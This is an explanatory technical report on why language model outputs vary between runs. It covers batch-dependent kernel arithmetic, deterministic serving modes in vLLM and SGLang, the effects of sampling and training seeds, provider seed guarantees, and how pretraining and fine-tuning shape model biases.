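A kernel is a program that carries out a single operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoRun* how batch size affects a kernel that adds four numbers for each request. With two processors and one request in the batch, the kernel splits the sum so that both processors have work. One adds the first pair of numbers, the other adds the second, and the kernel combines the results. With four requests, both processors have enough work without splitting, so each adds a request's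 numbers from left to right. If the machine rounds every result to three significant digits and a request's numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4, the answer is 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one.

Traffic changes the order of addition mainly through batch size, but also through how servers split long prompts into chunks and cache the intermediate results for text they have already processed. In an example from *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a server processes the first 100 tokens of a request together and generates the next 50 one at a time, which groups the additions differently than processing all 150 together would. In *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026), the widely used serving program vLLM, in its ordinary mode, computed identical scores with and without a cached prompt opening in only 3 of 14 comparisons. Agents are probably more exposed to this than chatbots because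 they resend a growing prompt at every step, and other customers' traffic can determine how much of it is still in the cache.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He in September 2025, argues that random timing among parallel processors is mostly not why answers vary when a model responds to prompts. Timing is a common explanation because the order of addition can change if a GPU adds the processors' results as they arrive. Some kernels do this with an operation called an atomic add, but a typical pass through a language model contains no atomic adds, because kernel designers have found ways to combine partial sums in a set order with almost no loss of speed. Horace He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same bits each time.

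A server that received exactly the same set of requests would therefore give the same answers. In practice the answers vary because other users' requests vary, and a customer can't see or control those requests. Servers that run on CPUs have the same problem. The common explanation fits training better, because some training kernels do use atomic adds.

Thinking Machines Lab quotes a sentence from Yuan and colleagues as an example of the mistaken explanation. The mistake doesn't affect the measurements by Yuan's team, because they changed the batch size and the hardware directly and recorded the results.

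### From a near-tie to a different text

Yuan and colleagues show the top candidate tokens at a point where two answers to the same question diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. Under softmax at temperature 1, the difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the score for "know" was about 0.125 higher than the score for "have" in the first run and 0.0002 lower in the second. A single rounding step would produce a shift of 0.125 if the scores were stored in BF16 and lay between 16 and 32.

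The top-scoring token usually leads by a wide margin. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the top two scores at 2.6 million positions in the output of three small models. The median gap ranged from 4 to 19 across the models, and even a gap of 4 makes the top token 55 times as likely as the runner-up. But at about one per cent of positions, the gap was below 0.1.

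Long replies pass through many such positions. If each token has a chance p of flipping, the chance that a reply of L tokens contains at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)^L

Cooper and colleagues found that moving a model to a different type of GPU typically changed the gap between the two most likely tokens by 0.063 in BF16. Roughly 0.6 per cent of positions have a gap smaller than that. Only half of the changes narrow the gap, so p, the chance that the model picks a different token at a given position, is about 0.3 per cent. By this estimate, 27 per cent of 100-token replies and 79 per cent of 500-token replies would diverge. A fuller version of the calculation by Cooper and colleagues typically overestimated the measured rates by a factor of 1.5, which is close enough to support the explanation.

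Changing the mix of requests on one GPU has a smaller effect than changing the GPU type. The gap stayed exactly the same at 95 to 99 per cent of positions. At most about 25 per cent of replies differed, compared with 31 to 100 per cent of problems when the GPU type changed.

Once two replies to the same prompt differ by one token, they rarely match for long again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 chat requests on Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then repeated them on a server receiving six requests per second. The two versions of a reply usually shared their first few hundred tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, however, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

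In its main experiment, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

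That first split accounts for little of the variety. The 8 minority replies can supply at most 8 of the 80 texts, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions at later near-ties. The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match at most 8 per cent of the time. This is a very poor result by the strictest grade of repeatability, but it could be much better by looser grades, because Queens is part of New York City and both openings are correct.

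Final answers change far less often than wording. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through SGLang, another widely used serving program, and found that changing only the load altered the answers to 33 of them (2.5 per cent).

### Reasoning models and numerical precision

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer have more chances to diverge. Yuan and colleagues tested two small reasoning models and two non-reasoning models at temperature zero. They used 12 configurations, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). They repeated the tests in BF16, FP32 and FP16, a 16-bit format with slightly more precision than BF16.

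The largest effect was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems:

| Model | Spread in accuracy, BF16 | Spread in accuracy, FP16 | Spread in accuracy, FP32 | Spread in reply length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 points | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 points | 6.0 | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 0 | 211 tokens |
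| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 1.3 | 0 | 119 tokens |

The spread is the standard deviation across the 12 configurations. Part of the difference in length comes from the test's output limits, which were 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so a spread of 9.2 points equals about three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point in BF16, although more than 90 per cent of its replies diverged somewhere. As in the coding benchmark, gains and losses on individual problems largely cancelled out.

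In FP32, only 2.2 per cent of the replies diverged. The additions still happen in a different order, but higher precision makes the resulting shifts so small that they seldom flip a near-tie between tokens. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of tokens at risk falls in proportion to the size of the shift. Ten times the precision therefore gives about a tenth as many flips, but no level of precision rules them out.

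FP32 also doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. It used 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of replies diverged.

Their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2024 and early 2025. The Feynman test shows that the mechanism also applies to larger models, but the spread may not be 9 points for them.

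### Kernels that always add in the same order

The simplest remedy is to process each request alone, so that no other request can affect it. Gond and colleagues reject this because it gives up batching, which makes serving affordable.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that each request's numbers are added in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens) needed new kernels because they involve long sums.

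Attention was the hardest operation to make batch-invariant. An ordinary kernel processing 1,000 earlier tokens might split them into four groups of 250 to use four processors, and into a different number of groups when the load changes. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the group size, so the 1,000 tokens always form three groups of 256 and one of 232.

With the new batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The kernels make the model resolve a near-tie the same way each time it gets the same prompt, but not necessarily the better way. If the refund agent's scores for "refund" and "escalate" are almost equal, the kernels would make it choose the same one every time for that exact prompt, but it could choose the other if a customer added a comma.

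Deterministic mode is slower because the kernel can no longer adapt to the load. In Thinking Machines Lab's first test, a server with one GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies in ordinary mode and 55 seconds in deterministic mode. A better attention kernel cut the deterministic time to 42 seconds.

SGLang's developers built a deterministic mode on these kernels within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports a test in which ordinary mode produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials and deterministic mode produced only one. The slowdown averaged 34 per cent with the two faster attention kernels.

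Later measurements showed a larger slowdown in some settings. Zhao and colleagues timed one decoding step for a batch of 32 requests at 19.4 milliseconds in vLLM's ordinary mode and 88.4 milliseconds in its batch-invariant mode. LMSYS had tested a model with 8 billion parameters on one GPU, and Zhao and colleagues used much larger models, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

The slowdown also affects users who did not ask for determinism. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, and in ordinary mode the system produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

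### Checking, padding and fixing the choice of kernel

LLM-42 avoids that penalty by generating text with the ordinary fast kernels and checking it afterwards. The server generates a few dozen candidate tokens for a request in whatever batch is running. It then feeds them back through the model in a single pass of fixed size that always adds numbers in the same order. If the tokens match, the server sends them to the user. At the first mismatch, it uses the token from the check, discards the remaining candidates and resumes from there. It also replaces the cached intermediate results with those from the check, because small errors in the cache could otherwise affect later tokens.

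The server had to regenerate 6.8 per cent of its output when it checked 32 tokens at a time and 46.4 per cent when it checked 256, because one mismatch invalidates every token after it. Short checks use the GPU inefficiently, so LLM-42 checks short stretches from several requests together. It produced 911 tokens per second when one of 11 requests had to be deterministic. When every request had to be deterministic, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on every workload except one, where it was 6 per cent slower.

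CoRun keeps the batch size fixed because most fast kernels then give a request the same result in any position within the batch. It processes each prompt alone, then generates replies in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy entries. This cut the 88.4-millisecond step to 32.6 milliseconds and raised throughput by 15 to 324 per cent over vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

Padding wastes computation when few requests are active. With a single request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the padded size exceeded 64, so it suits large offline jobs better than services with few simultaneous users. Zhao and colleagues tested its determinism with only 32 prompts per model and up to eight tokens per reply, which is far too short to catch a split like the one at token 103. However, they also checked that the probabilities matched exactly, which is a stricter test than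 comparing words.

Detent observes that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant if their settings stay the same. The variation comes from the serving program, which selects kernels and settings according to the current batch. Detent finds the few values in the selection code through which the batch affects this choice and replaces them with constants tuned in advance for the expected traffic. If a request falls outside the conditions for which those constants are valid, the server stops with an error instead of switching to another kernel.

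### What engines and hosted services offer in late 2026

A developer who runs an open-weight model can switch on deterministic inference in both main serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation calls the feature a beta, lists the models tested with it and covers recent hardware from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documentation also lists several types of hardware. Both modes are off by default, and they also work above temperature zero if the request includes a sampling seed.

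The speeds below are relative to each program's ordinary mode unless the table gives another comparison. The figures for vLLM, SGLang and Detent come from Xin and colleagues, who ran models with 30 and 70 billion parameters on four GPUs.

| System | Status | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | Beta, off by default | 2.8 to 10.3 times as long per token |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | Available, off by default | 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token |
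| Detent | Research system for both programs | 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token |
| LLM-42 | Research system built on SGLang | 2 per cent less output with one deterministic request in 11 |
| CoRun | Research system built on vLLM | Slower than ordinary vLLM in most tests, faster than its batch-invariant mode |
| Vosti | Research system with a formal proof | Slower than ordinary vLLM and SGLang, and than SGLang's deterministic mode |

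Deterministic modes don't guarantee determinism for every model. Qin and colleagues compared complete sets of scores from vLLM and SGLang while varying the batch, prompt chunking and cache use. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores matched in all 784 comparisons under vLLM's batch-invariant mode. With Google's Gemma3-4B, both programs' deterministic modes produced mismatches, and 193 to 256 of 296 batch comparisons agreed, depending on the program and attention kernel. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, so developers should check the list before relying on the mode. A mismatch in scores doesn't always change a token, and Qin and colleagues don't treat every mismatch as a bug.

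Their own system, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof that scheduling and caching cannot affect a request's scores, and its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The proof depends on assumptions about the software that translates the kernels for the GPU. It also shows only that the scores are repeatable, so a system that always returned the same wrong scores would satisfy the definition.

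The evidence is weaker for hosted models. According to tianpan.co's *The Deterministic Seed Your Provider Treated as a Hint, Not a Contract* (2026), no major commercial provider had put batch-invariant kernels into its general-purpose service by June 2026. The source is one engineer's blog, but the claim is plausible because using these kernels for everyone would add overhead to every request. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for training and inference with "minimal performance overhead". Its stated reasons for using them are debugging and consistent later training, which don't guarantee that customers of DeepSeek's public service will get identical replies.

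Getting identical text from repeated runs matters most to people who test and audit agents. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and Gond and colleagues expect only a small share of live traffic to need deterministic output. For business processes, *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes letting runs vary and checking each result before it takes effect.

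### When the hardware or software changes

Batch invariance holds only while the rest of the system stays the same. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, kernel version, number format and the number of GPUs that share the model. Xin and colleagues limit their guarantee to one deployment and one version of the serving program. Upgrading a server can therefore change the replies that the same weights give to the same prompts, even if every reply is repeatable both before and after the upgrade.

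*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that lets outsiders verify a model's output by running the model again. Outputs matched in every test on two separate machines with the same type of GPU, NVIDIA's H100, but none matched between an H100 and the older A100. The system's deterministic kernels added only 1.8 per cent to the running time.

Different GPU types give different results for two reasons. Software libraries select different kernels for each type, and the specialised circuits that multiply matrices round their intermediate results in ways that NVIDIA does not document and that differ between generations. Automatic tuning adds more variation because it times several kernel settings on the local machine and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same tuning search on three types of GPU, it chose the same setting on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the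 search on one GPU changed the chosen setting for 1 of the 9.

Their remedy, ReproFuse, uses one fixed setting for each shape and replaces the specialised circuits with slower ones that follow a published arithmetic standard. With it, matrix multiplications gave identical bits on all three GPU types, and the system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It does not yet cover attention. Across 12 combinations of model and test, the output for one problem still differed between GPUs because the top two scores were exactly tied on the H100 at one token out of 381,426, but the final answer was the same.

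Cooper and colleagues also found a much simpler cause. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight sent the model a different prompt. This alone made up to 37.6 per cent of replies appear to differ between GPUs, until they held the date constant. A refund agent whose instructions include the current date would have the same problem, and deterministic kernels would not prevent it.

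## What does fixing a random seed settle?

Fixing the sampling seed makes a model's random draws repeat, but the same draws give the same text only if the model's probabilities also repeat. Fixing the training seed helps a developer rebuild the same model, but it doesn't make a finished model's answers repeatable.

### How a seeded draw picks a token

A computer's random numbers usually come from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. To pick a token, the server lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. It then takes the next number in the sequence and picks the token whose stretch of the line contains that number.

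Suppose the refund agent gives "refund" a probability of 0.600, "escalate" 0.300 and "deny" 0.100. Random draws from 0 to 0.600 pick "refund", and draws from 0.600 to 0.900 pick "escalate", so a draw of 0.598 picks "refund". If the server is handling a different number of requests the next time, rounding might lower the probability of "refund" to 0.597. The seed would still produce a draw of 0.598, but that draw would now pick "escalate".

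The chance that a draw lands in the gap equals the gap's width, here 0.003. The risk is smaller for most tokens, because a model gives them a probability close to 1 and rounding then hardly moves the boundaries.

At temperature zero the server does not sample at random, so the seed has no effect. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) compared 12,018 pairs of outputs generated with two different seeds, and every pair matched byte for byte. Changing the number format from FP16 to BF16 altered 36 to 53 per cent of the outputs from one group of models.

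At temperatures above zero, changing the seed can change a model's decision as well as its wording. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested how consistently Llama 3.1 8B refuses harmful requests, running each request with five seeds. The verdict from a single run matched the verdict from all five 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0, 92.8 per cent at 0.7 and 90.3 per cent at 1.0. These figures slightly overstate the agreement because the single run is one of the five. Random sampling can't explain the mismatches at temperature 0, so rounding or the model that judged the replies is a more likely cause.

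### Sharing one seed between requests

Setting the same seed for every request, as a developer might do to make a whole service repeatable, also links requests that should be independent. *Break Step* (2026) sent a server 64 identical prompts with one shared seed and asked for 64 completions of each. Only 64 of the 4,096 completions were distinct, because every request got the same set. With 64 different prompts, nearly all the completions were distinct, but the paper's measure of agreement was still higher with a shared seed (25 per cent) than with none (9 per cent).

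The responses agree because every request uses the same random numbers in the same order. If the server lists tokens from most to least probable, a first draw of 0.97 gives every customer's response an unlikely first token. A bad draw when the refund agent makes its decision could then affect many customers at once.

In a repeatability test, sharing a seed across runs can also make the agent seem far more consistent than it is, because ten runs may amount to one run counted ten times. The simplest fix is to give each request its own seed and record it. *Break Step* does this by reserving a separate block of a million seeds for each experiment.

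### Replaying a request on a hosted service

Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, had a language model write small programs that simulate games and puzzles. For a puzzle in which a gripper moves blocks between stacks, they sent the same request 50 times with the same seed through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to other companies' servers. The first three replies contained three different programs.

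Of the 50 programs, 18 (36 per cent) reproduced the puzzle's rules exactly. When the seed changed with each request, 14 of 25 (56 per cent) did. With so few replies, that difference could be due to chance, so the test is no evidence that fixing the seed helped. When the full system planned with an exact program, it solved 95 per cent of its attempts at the puzzle. With an inexact program, it solved none.

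Fixing a seed makes output much more repeatable on a server that the developer controls. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) re-sent identical requests, with the same seed, from customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A hosted model at temperature 1 reproduced none of the four replies that could be compared, while the researchers' own server reproduced all 34 calls and both complete runs, bit for bit. Four replies is a very small sample, and the host may have silently discarded the seed.

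The hosted test was small partly because agents are hard to replay. Of the 56 calls in the repeated runs, 52 came after the run had diverged from the original.

### What providers promise

OpenAI introduced its seed setting in November 2023 and offered "(mostly) consistent outputs" in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023). Three years later, no major provider promises more than that in its documentation, and developers can no longer set the temperature on some newer models. The table below draws on OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference (May 2026), Google's *Content generation parameters* (July 2026), Google's Gemini configuration page for Firebase (August 2026), and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* (November 2026).

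| Service | Seed | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | In beta; best effort, no guarantee | 0 to 2, but support for settings varies by model |
| Google, Gemini | Best effort, no guarantee | Deprecated; Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore it |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Not among the sampling settings in the guide | Developers should leave it out; some values cause an error |

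OpenAI's replies can include a fingerprint, a code that identifies the server configuration. If the fingerprint changes, the same seed may give a different reply. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, makes the same best-effort promise. It warns that replies are generally less repeatable when the request sets a higher limit on their length. This makes sense because a longer reply involves more random draws that can go differently.

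It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep its seed setting. The company recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that Responses has no seed setting and that the one in Chat Completions is deprecated. OpenAI's reference lists the Chat Completions setting as a beta feature.

A setting can also have no effect without causing an error. According to OpenRouter, this happens when a request sets the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 through its gateway. A developer who relies on a low temperature should therefore check that changing it changes how much the replies vary.

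For the Gemini models that ignore temperature, Google recommends putting explicit rules in the system instructions to make responses more deterministic. The rules change the probabilities the model samples from instead of controlling the random draws. If the shop's policy is "refund any item that arrives broken and costs under 50 dollars", the model may give a refund such a high probability that nearly every draw picks it. The rules still help when the server's load changes, because a shift of 0.003 in the probabilities then seldom changes the response.

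### What a training seed decides

Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so the training seed determines less than it does in pretraining. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The seed then determines the starting values of some of the added weights and the order of the training examples.

The order of training examples matters because each example changes the weights that the next one acts on. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and the model gives a refund if the weight is positive and refuses if it is negative. Training on a complaint that staff refunded moves the weight halfway to 1, and training on one that they refused moves it halfway to −1. If the refund comes first, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to −0.25, so the model would refuse the next customer. If the refusal comes first, the weight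 goes to −0.5 and then to 0.25, so the model would give the same customer a refund.

Real training takes much smaller steps, which evens out most of this effect. But a large model has billions of weights, and many combinations of their values fit the training data about equally well. Two models that fit the data about equally well can still behave differently on requests the data don't cover.

### How far training seeds move safety scores

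In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of ordinary instructions with the safety-related questions removed. They repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They gave every model 440 unsafe requests and used the share it fulfilled as its harmfulness score.

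In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes scored from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. The models answered at temperature 0.7, so some of the difference comes from random sampling of the answers. If every answer were an independent draw at the average rate, five tests of one unchanged model would typically span at most about 5 points. The training seed therefore probably contributed to the 9-point gap, although the widest gap in a large experiment is partly luck. Scores also varied at temperature zero, where only the training seed differed.

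The direction of the change was much more repeatable than its size. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination of model and data. Smaller effects were less reliable. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed could have concluded the opposite.

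### When seeds outweigh the changes a developer makes

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. For weeks they compared training recipes and data sets by how well the resulting models scored on Greek questions. Then they retrained one version of Qwen3.6-35B three times, changing only the seed. The models always output the most probable token, so the differences between them came from training.

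| Training seed | Average score | Logic score | Replies without the requested answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe the researchers had measured from single runs, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. It was also roughly twice the test's usual margin of error of ±3.4 points. That margin accounts only for chance in which 1,000 questions are in the test, not for the training seed or any random sampling during text generation.

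Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but its 95 per cent confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7. Two of the scores are almost identical, so the seed may cause an occasional bad run instead of steady variation.

Some behaviours changed little when the seed changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, at a typical length of 132 to 152 words. The steady length is better evidence of stability, because the Greek score was already at its maximum and had little room to vary. The models were much less consistent in ending with the requested answer line, with failure rates ranging from 3 to 41 per cent. In an agent, a similar failure could leave the software unable to read a tool call.

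A seed can also change which answers a model favours without changing its skill. On logic questions with the answers true, false and unknown, one change of seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled correctly from 84.7 to 17.3 per cent. The model answered "unknown" instead, while its results on false and unknown statements stayed the same. A change of seed could similarly make a refund agent escalate valid claims instead of paying them.

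To separate a real improvement from seed noise, a developer has to train each version several times. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of runs per version:

n ≈ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the improvement to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. With σ at 4.4 points, detecting an improvement of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per version, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. They lacked the resources for either. The only accuracy effect they still trust, a 6.9-point difference between recipes, comes from 15 separately trained models.

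### Reinforcement learning and pretraining

Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation because the model learns from its own random attempts. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SD-Search*, train agents to search for information with a common method called GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at each question, and the software scores each attempt against the rest of the group:

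advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a refund agent makes four attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If two succeed, the advantages are 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. If none succeeds, all the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from that question. The random draws therefore determine how the model's weights change, and the updated model then makes the next group of attempts.

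Repeating such a run takes a lot of computing time. In *SD-Search*, 200 training steps for a model with 3 billion parameters took 11.9 hours on eight GPUs, so ten seeds would take about five days. Ma and colleagues treat a score of 0.428 against a rival's 0.430 as a tie, and they took many of the rivals' scores from published papers instead of retraining those systems. Pretraining takes far more computing time. A company that rents a model gets the result of whichever seed the provider used.

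### A training seed is used only once

The training seed's effects are fixed in the weights once training ends, and the agent uses the same weights for every request. If an unlucky seed made the shop's agent too ready to refuse, the agent will stay that way. This constant bias can reduce the developer's control over the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't make two runs of the same agent differ. A sampling seed, by contrast, affects each request separately.

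The training seed matters again when someone rebuilds the model, such as when the shop fine-tunes a new version on the same examples or an auditor tries to reproduce the original. Reusing the old seed may not reproduce the same model, because some training kernels add numbers in an order that varies between runs. Saving the weights is safer, since a copy of them is the same model and needs no seed.

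The training seed can still affect how repeatable the finished agent is. Suppose one seed produces an agent that refunds a borderline claim 95 per cent of the time, and another produces one that refunds it 55 per cent of the time. Two independent runs would agree about 90 per cent of the time for the first agent, but only about half the time for the second. A developer who retrains an agent should therefore measure its repeatability again, even if the data have not changed.

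### Keeping the best of several seeds

Different training seeds produce models that really differ, so a developer can train several and keep the best. In the Greek study, this would mainly have avoided the bad run, since the other two scores were 0.2 points apart. If one run in three does go wrong, the chance that two runs both go wrong is one in nine.

However, the winner's score will usually be too high. A model can come first because it is better or because the test happened to suit it, and picking the top score favours both. If the true quality of the models varies with standard deviation s, the test adds an independent error with standard deviation e, and both follow a bell curve, then the best of five will on average be better than a typical model by

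1.16 × s² / √(s² + e²)

while its test score will be higher by 1.16 × √(s² + e²). With s at 4 points and e at 3, the winner scores 5.8 points above average but is really only 3.7 points better. The other 2.1 points are luck and will disappear on new tasks. The developer should therefore choose the winner on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

If a developer trains a new method with five seeds and compares the best result with a single run of the old method, the comparison is biased towards the new one. With a spread of 4.4 points between seeds, the new method would score about 5 points higher on average even if the two were equally good. Using the same number of seeds for both methods and comparing their averages removes this bias.

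The choice also depends on what the test measures. A team that keeps the model with the highest task score leaves the model's harmfulness to chance, and Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness can vary considerably between seeds. The test should include every behaviour the team cares about, such as refusals and the format of tool calls.

Choosing the best sampling seed is much less useful. A developer could try 100 sampling seeds on a benchmark and keep the one with the highest score, but the model's weights would be the same for all of them. The chosen seed scored highest only because its random draws suited those particular prompts. When a customer describes the broken lamp in different words, the model's output probabilities change, and the same draws no longer give an advantage.

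## How much of an agent's behaviour comes from the pretraining corpus?

Before fine-tuning, the pretraining corpus determines much of a model's knowledge and which responses it is most likely to give. Researchers can still detect some of these tendencies in finished models, but later training can weaken or reverse them, sometimes with very few examples. Removing a subject from the corpus changes the model's knowledge more than its behaviour.

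### Removing text and adding text

A developer can change a corpus by removing documents or adding them. Software removes documents by searching for unwanted subjects and deleting the matches before training starts. To add documents, developers usually have other language models write synthetic ones, such as news articles and stories, that describe the behaviour they want. Developers can add these as late as midtraining, so they can start from an existing model. Removal usually means pretraining from the beginning, because deleting a document after training doesn't undo what the model learned from it.

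Adding or deleting training passages changes a model's tendencies because the model predicts text best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose a corpus contains 100 passages in which a customer reports a cracked lamp, and the shop gives a refund in 70 and refuses in 30. If nothing else distinguishes the passages, the model should learn to give a refund a probability of 70 per cent. Adding 100 passages that end in a refund raises this to 170 out of 200, or 85 per cent. Deleting 20 of the refusals instead raises it to 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent. The response to a particular request can still vary after either change. Two independent runs would agree 58 per cent of the time with the original corpus, 75 per cent after the addition and 78 per cent after the deletion.

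A pretraining corpus rarely contains a customer's exact situation, so the model draws on passages about similar situations. One document can therefore influence replies to many prompts, including some the developer never considered.

Few companies that deploy agents pretrain their own models, so most can influence the corpus only by choosing a base model, the model that pretraining produces. How much that choice matters depends on how strongly the base model's tendencies persist after fine-tuning.

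### Cognitive biases and the base model

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated this by measuring 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice. To test for anchoring, for example, they had the model act as a manager and decide what share of some testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. They asked for the share either directly or after asking whether the manager intended to allocate more than 74 per cent, a figure that should not affect the answer.

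For most of the biases, the score compares the answers to the two versions:

bias score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the answer to the neutral version and a₂ is the answer to the other version. The researchers set k to 1 or −1 so that a positive score means the model shifted the way people usually do. A model that answers 50 per cent and then 70 per cent scores 20/70, or 0.29.

Itzhak and colleagues used two base models with public fine-tuning data. The original developers had fine-tuned OLMo-7B on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5-11B on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model separately on each data set, with three seeds per combination, producing 12 models. Models that share fine-tuning data should have similar biases if the biases come from that data, whereas models that share a base model should have similar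 biases if they come from pretraining.

The seed alone changed some scores considerably. Three copies of OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, while their accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed at 45 or 46 per cent. Averaging over the seeds gave steadier scores, but these correlated only moderately with the scores of the original fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

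To compare whole patterns of bias, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space. They then grouped the points by base model and, separately, by fine-tuning data. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For one model, it is

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other models in its group and b is the average distance to the models in the other group. The score for a grouping is the average over all models. It is close to 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 if models are no nearer to their own group than to the other.

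| Grouping | One score per bias | One score per test scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral models, per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |

Grouping by base model fits better than grouping by fine-tuning data in every column, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. However, the base-model score of 0.104 is low. On average, a model was only about 11 per cent closer to models with the same base than to models with the other base. For fine-tuning data, the difference was about 4 per cent. Neither the base model nor the fine-tuning data came close to determining a model's biases. Differences between seeds lower both scores because they spread out the models within every group.

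The clearest single case is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On logically valid arguments, all six OLMo models scored below zero and all six T5 models scored above it, whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on. This shows that a base model's tendency can survive a change of fine-tuning data, but not how often it does, since the researchers chose this bias because the two families already differed on it.

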